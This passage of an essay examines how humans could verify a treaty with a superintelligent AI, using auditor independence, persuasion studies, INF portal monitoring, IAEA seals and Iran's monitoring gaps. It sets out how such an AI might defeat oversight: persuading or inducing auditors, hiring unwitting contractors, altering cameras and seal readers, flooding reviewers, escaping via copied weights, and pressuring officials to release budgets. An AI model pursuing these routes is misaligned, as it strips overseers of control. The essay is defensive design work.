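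The experts whom the Swiss Federal Chancellery consulted recommended voting components from different manufacturers. They expected this to increase security exponentially, because an error in one component does no harm while another works properly. They were right about errors that occur separately, but four servers running the same Scytl code shared every flaw in it. The Chancellery agreed that components should differ, but planned the change for about five years after the relaunch, and only if there was money. Swiss Post estimated that the most important independent components would cost about 2 million francs to introduce and up to 800,000 francs a year to run. The parties to a treaty with a superintelligence could easily afford that, although it is a lot of money for a few small cantons.

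Requiring every auditor to agree also makes it more likely that an honest AI will be blocked. If each of the five auditors wrongly objects 5% of the time, at least one will object in about 23% of quarters. Requiring only three approvals would reduce wrongful blocks to about 0.1% of quarters, but it would raise the chance of a wrong approval, even with independent auditors, from 0.001% to nearly 0.9%. It seems better to keep the strict rule and make objections quick to resolve, because a delayed budget is easier to fix than an escaped copy.

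Treaty designers can partly measure whether auditors miss the same loopholes. They could secretly plant 100 loopholes in practice specifications. If two auditors each miss ten and their mistakes are independent, they should have only about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the second auditor adds little. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this kind of overlap among separately written programs, and auditors who studied the same textbooks may well show it too. But the test uses loopholes that people could invent, so it is weak evidence of how the auditors would fare against loopholes only a superintelligence would think of.

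### Common causes that a superintelligence could supply

The 1% in the table is only an illustration. Nobody knows how to estimate the true figure when the auditors' opponent is a superintelligence. It could be far higher, because the AI would be looking for a way to defeat all five at once.

A good argument is one such way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had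 people take a quiz for money while a chat partner argued for a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering people towards both right and wrong answers than human persuaders who were paid for succeeding.

These results don't apply directly to a treaty. The participants were ordinary people in short conversations, whereas auditors would be specialists who know that the AI may be trying to mislead them. But the models tested are now old, and a superintelligence might have years to prepare its case. The finding about factual claims is the most troubling, because good auditors change their minds when they see new evidence, and a treaty can't forbid that.

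An AI could also influence every auditor without arguing. It could offer a cancer treatment in two years if the treaty continues. All five auditors would then have a reason to hope that the answer is "complied", even though none has taken a bribe and the treatment may be real. The AI could also act long before the first audit, for instance by writing the course that teaches auditors what a safe specification looks like. And if the auditors all use the same AI assistant to summarise the formula, one misleading summary could fool them all.

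The remedies for dishonesty don't work well against persuasion. A repeat check in Gujarat exposed a false reading because inspectors could measure the same chimney again. But if the AI persuades an auditor that the 1% threshold is harmless, the auditor who reports that opinion has not misreported anything, and a colleague who heard the same argument may agree.

Limiting contact is more promising, because an argument can't persuade people who never hear it. The auditors who approve the specification could work without speaking to the AI or reading anything it wrote except the formal text. A separate group could read the AI's explanations and pass on only claims the auditors can check themselves, holding back a claim such as "experts regard 1% as a sensible threshold". Auditors should also record their opinions before they talk to each other, so that one persuaded member can't win over the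 rest unnoticed.

These rules would slow the work and keep some sensible explanations from the auditors, who might then object to a harmless clause because nobody could explain it to them. The rules also can't undo influence from before the treaty, unless the pool includes people who have had little to do with AI. Such people are becoming rare, and few of them would understand the formula.

### Should AI systems be auditors?

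AI auditors would have several advantages over human ones. They could read every line of a specification and the software around it, which the human auditors in the Swiss case did not manage. The treaty body could also test them far more thoroughly, using thousands of planted loopholes, because each copy of a model can start afresh, while a person learns from earlier tests and gets tired. It could erase a copy's memory after each audit, so that the superintelligent AI would have no long relationship with an auditor to exploit. Money would presumably not tempt AI auditors either.

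The main objection is that an AI auditor might side with the prover. The two may descend from the same model or have learned from the same data, and the prover may be able to predict exactly which sentence will make the auditor overlook a fault. It could practise privately on a copy of the auditor, which it can't do with a human. A thousand copies of one model count as a single auditor in the table above, since whatever fools one will probably fool them all. Models from different companies would be better, but they may have learned from each other's output.

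It is therefore safest to treat AI auditors like the prover, using their objections but giving their approval no weight. A corrupted AI auditor can then do harm only by staying silent or raising false alarms. Its silence is dangerous if human auditors review less carefully because a machine has already checked. The treaty body could counter this by having the humans finish their review before they see the machine's findings.

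### Publishing everything

Haines and colleagues argue that without a legal right to study voting systems, the only people with a reason to look for flaws are those who would secretly exploit them. The argument is even stronger for a treaty, because the AI must see the specification and the checker's rules to write its proof. Keeping these from the public would hide them only from people who might help. Publishing them would also let people other than the five official auditors look for flaws, and the AI may not have thought to influence those people.

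Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone competent examines it, though. The flaws in Zcash survived for years in published designs. Outsiders need time, readable documents and a reason to look. In 2019, Swiss Post's conditions for reviewing its code included a 45-day wait before publishing a flaw. The Chancellery's experts later advised against making reviewers sign such agreements.

Rewards for reporting flaws help, but their size matters. Rewards in the July 2026 test totalled about 38,000 francs, and Swiss Post had paid around 246,000 euros since its reward programme began. Someone who found a loophole in a treaty with a superintelligence could perhaps sell it to the AI for much more, so the treaty would have to offer very large rewards and pay them quickly.

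The AI could also try to overwhelm the reviewers with reports. Swiss Post received 85 reports and confirmed six, which a small team can handle. If an AI submitted 85,000 plausible reports under false names and each took an hour to dismiss, the work would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. A refundable deposit for each report would discourage this, though the treaty body would have to waive it for some people who can't afford it. The body could also accept only reports with an example that a program can test, such as a behaviour that the formula permits. Reviewers would then decide whether the behaviour matters.

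The treaty body should temporarily keep secret from the AI which inspections a second team will repeat, which practice specifications contain planted loopholes, and which auditors will be chosen by dice. It can publish all of this afterwards, with commitments made beforehand to show that it didn't change its choices. The detailed layout of a data centre is a harder case because it could help thieves steal the AI's weights. A larger group of inspectors from rival countries could examine the layout instead, but the AI could study that group more easily than the whole public.

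## Physical custody: seals, portals and missile factories

Suppose a team inspects a checking machine in January, finds nothing wrong and locks it in a room. In April the machine accepts the AI's proof. The inspection supports that result only if the same machine is still in the room and nobody has altered it. The humans therefore need custody, which is unbroken control over the machine from its inspection to each use.

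A 0.1% chance each day that somebody reaches the machine unnoticed becomes a chance of about 9% over a 90-day quarter (1 − 0.999<sup>90</sup>) and 97% over ten years. Inspecting the machine again after the verdict would not prove that nobody had tampered with it, because an intruder could have changed it for a day and then changed it back.

Inspecting the machine just before using it helps, because custody then has to last only as long as the check. Very old processors have a drawback here because they take longer to run the check. If a 6502 needs 14 hours for the proof, the risk in this example is about 0.06%, but if slow memory stretches the job to two months, the risk is about 6%.

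The verdict must also get safely from the room to the official who releases the computing budget. In Philipp's tests, a planted defect made the screen show "verified" for a rejected proof. A phone call is no safer if the AI can imitate the auditor's voice. Paper codes could be used instead. Before each quarter, the official draws two random 20-digit numbers, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and hands the auditors a copy in person. To forge an acceptance, an outsider would have to guess one number out of 10<sup>20</sup>, and more computing power would not improve the odds. If no message arrives, the official withholds the budget, so blocking the message doesn't help a cheat, although it could hurt an honest AI. The codes must be guarded too, but paper is easier to guard than a telephone network.

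### Thirteen years outside two missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factory gates around the clock under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

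American inspectors arrived in July 1988 at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals. Its plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so the inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

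The treaty let inspectors X-ray the railcars and open a canister eight times a year. The openings alone would have been a weak check. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was a hidden SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67%.

Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle that could hold something as large as the Pershing's first stage (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across). The inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod.

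Few of the people at Votkinsk were officers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts 23 employees of the contractor Hughes, including electronics technicians, translators and chefs. The inspectors worked in pairs and patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. They made two originals of every monthly report so each side could keep one, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They also depended on their hosts, who built their housing, escorted them on every outing and often refused them permission to leave the compound.

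The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. It was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to storing its data on magnetic tape. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not allow a scan. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviets moved it out anyway. The Americans took photographs and had the canister opened, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month.

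Custody of the first railcar worked during the argument because the inspectors never lost sight of it and could look inside at the end, but they had no way to stop the other two railcars.

INF monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, as the treaty had specified. The Russians left Magna, while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under another treaty, START. START did not allow X-rays, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency that ran the site. START's successor, New START, had no permanent monitoring at factories. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, notes that each side instead had to report within 48 hours when a treaty-limited item left a plant.

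Gate monitoring suits large objects. Inspectors at a data centre could count racks of AI chips in the same way, but a copy of the AI might fit on a few memory cards, which they would not detect by measuring what leaves. At the room with the checking machine, the danger is mostly in what comes in. The guards would have to stop a memory stick as well as a replacement computer, so the room should have one door and no network, and visitors should never be alone in it.

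### Seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN body that checks whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It can't station 30 people beside every container of uranium, so it relies largely on seals and cameras. An inspector measures the contents of a container, closes it and attaches a seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It also seals its own equipment, including cameras, to reveal any tampering.

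The traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a loop of wire with a copper and brass cap that has unique markings inside. To check it fully, the inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. In 2022 the IAEA presented a replacement made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with etched patterns that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld reader. On-the-spot checks matter for a treaty with quarterly decisions, because a warning from a distant laboratory could arrive after the humans have released the budget. The IAEA routinely does this work on a large scale, and in 2023 it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras.

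Seals are meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it, and tests suggest that many do this badly. Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories, tested more than 200 kinds, including some used in nuclear safeguards. One practised person could defeat every kind, usually within minutes. The results led the team to trust the seal itself less and put more emphasis on training inspectors. The IAEA describes its new seal as more secure, but a treaty should still assume that a capable intruder can get past any single seal. Seals are more useful in a room that people are also watching, because an intruder would need those minutes unobserved.

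The IAEA defines an anomaly as a condition that might result from cheating or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. Its list of possible anomalies includes tampering with its equipment, refusal of access, and any failure to reach an inspection goal, "regardless of the reason". The agency can therefore report that it no longer knows something without first proving that anyone cheated. A treaty could apply the same rule to a broken seal or a dead camera, which would avoid long arguments about whether the cause was malice or a power cut.

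### What Iran's monitoring gap cannot give back

Iran shows what can be lost when monitoring is interrupted. Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran has made. Without a production record, inspectors who counted every centrifuge Iran showed them still couldn't tell how many others it had.

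A second gap opened on June 13, 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined later. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A year later, the agency reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not give any information on the stockpile's size, composition or location.

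The gap was still open in November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr during the previous quarter. They had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes growing worry about the site, and in June the agency did not know exactly where the plant was.

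Suppose Iran let the inspectors back to weigh the uranium again, but presented only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms and said the rest lay under rubble. The missing 41 kilograms, if enriched further, would be roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. The inspectors might dig for months and still not know whether the bombing had scattered the material or someone had taken it.

Some gaps in custody under a treaty with an AI could be repaired, but others would be permanent. If guards lose sight of the checking machine for a night, the humans can discard it, inspect another one and run the same proof file again, losing only a machine and a few days. Recovery is harder with an interactive proof, because if the AI may have seen the random challenges early, the humans must repeat the whole session with new ones. If guards lose sight of a registered data centre for a night, a copy of the AI may have left,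 and no later inspection of that building can show that it didn't. Custody should therefore be strictest at the sites that hold the AI, even though the checking machine produces the verdict.

### Proposals for guarding AI machines

Recent reports on AI agreements between states borrow many of these methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. They also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

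A self-destructing enclosure would suit a cheap checking machine, because a false alarm would cost only a few hundred dollars and the check could be rerun. False alarms would be costly in a data centre with 200,000 expensive chips, so operators would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

*Verification for International AI Governance* considers putting the data centre that both sides would verify on a neutral site. It judged that rules about data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025, but could be after about five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says engineers still have to build tamper-proof server enclosures and small clusters that rivals can guard together. It warns that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until there is much more progress, and that many of the technologies have not been stress-tested. It considers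 whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

These reports mainly address cheating by governments, though Scher and Thiergart name highly capable AI as a new kind of threat to verification. They say most of the methods they discuss need years of research. There is little evidence that designs not yet tested against a determined human team would withstand a superintelligence.

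### Guards against an adversary without hands

An AI can hire people to do physical work it can't do itself, such as picking a lock. It could set up an ordinary-looking company, win the contract to service the air conditioning and send a technician with a sealed box to install. The technician wouldn't need to know who the client was. Background checks look for debts, grudges and foreign contacts, and an honest person following a normal work order may have none of these. A permanent site like Votkinsk needs workers from many trades, and the AI could approach anyone there, from the guards' cook to their commander.

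The AI could also exploit the guards' own machines. Modern cameras and the handheld readers that check seals are small computers. If the AI can alter the camera, the screen may show an empty corridor while someone walks down it. If it can alter the reader or its database, a replaced seal may look genuine. The humans could instead post people in the room and use film cameras and printed photographs of the seals. These methods are slower and more expensive, but that matters little for one room.

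The treaty could also require guards to work in pairs drawn from rival governments, since they would be less likely to share an employer, a supplier or a friend. This helps against bribery, but both guards might still believe the same forged order from headquarters, so any instruction to open the room should arrive on paper through two separate offices. The guards could buy their own supplies from shops they choose on the day, which would give the AI less time to prepare a delivery.

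None of this makes a site safe against someone who can try every route at once, but a treaty designer can reduce how much depends on any single site.

### One vault or twenty machines

Suppose a cheater has a 5% chance of secretly reaching a well-guarded checking machine. If four governments each keep one and the budget requires all four to accept, the cheater must reach all of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of reaching all four is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or one in 160,000. Spreading the machines among rivals also means the humans don't need one site that everybody trusts.

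The attempts may not be independent. One delivery company may serve all four sites, and a common cause like this would matter more than adding a fifth machine, just as a common cause did with the auditors. The governments should therefore use different suppliers, as well as different hardware and checkers, and not tell each other which ones they picked.

With 20 governments holding machines, one of them is also more likely to block an honest AI through error or spite. But a simple proof format like Metamath's makes a wrong rejection easy to resolve. A machine that rejects a proof can print the step that failed, and people can check by hand whether that step follows the rules, so a government that can't point to a bad step has no grounds for blocking the AI. The cheater now has to keep every honest machine from finding the fault, and since the proof is public, it can't know how many universities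 and hobbyists are also checking.

The same arrangement would make the AI's weights easier to steal. A cheater must reach every machine to forge a verdict, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, 20 sites have an 18% chance of at least one theft. Customers' messages in the traffic logs raise the same concern. The humans should therefore keep the weights in as few places as possible and spread the checkers widely.

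Dispersed checking protects only the verdict on the proof. The humans still depend on guards to stop someone from carrying a copy of the AI out of a registered data centre.

### Acting on a failed check

Even perfect inspectors can only report what they see. At Votkinsk, they photographed the missiles, wrote down their objections and watched the railcars leave. The dispute ended because both governments wanted the INF Treaty to survive. The treaty later lost that support. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, and its eventual remedy was to withdraw from the treaty, which it formally did in 2019, according to NTI.

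On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement, but the finding gave the board no means of forcing Iran to let inspectors in. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and inspectors soon had far less access. When the board demanded information in November, Iran declared the same day that a separate deal on restoring inspections was over.

A proof-based treaty starts from a better position, because the humans don't have to seize anything. If the check fails, they withhold the next computing budget. But by then hospitals, banks and armies may depend on the AI. An official who withholds the budget over one unexplained broken seal could cause immediate harm to prevent a danger that may not exist. The AI could offer a plausible explanation and promise to fix the problem by the following week, and releasing the budget just this once would look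 reasonable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement, so that no government can abuse it. That makes sense for drastic steps such as destroying the AI, but if the same rule applied to withholding the budget, the AI could block it by persuading one party. The treaty should instead withhold the budget automatically after a failed check and require several parties to approve its release.

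The humans must also be physically able to stop the AI. They could practise by cutting power each quarter to one registered site chosen by dice, and by having hospitals run without the AI for a day. A drill would reveal a switch that no longer works, or a service that can't cope, while the AI is still complying with the treaty. Each drill would also cost money and annoy people, and a government that cancels the drills for that reason is unlikely to withhold the budget when a check fails.
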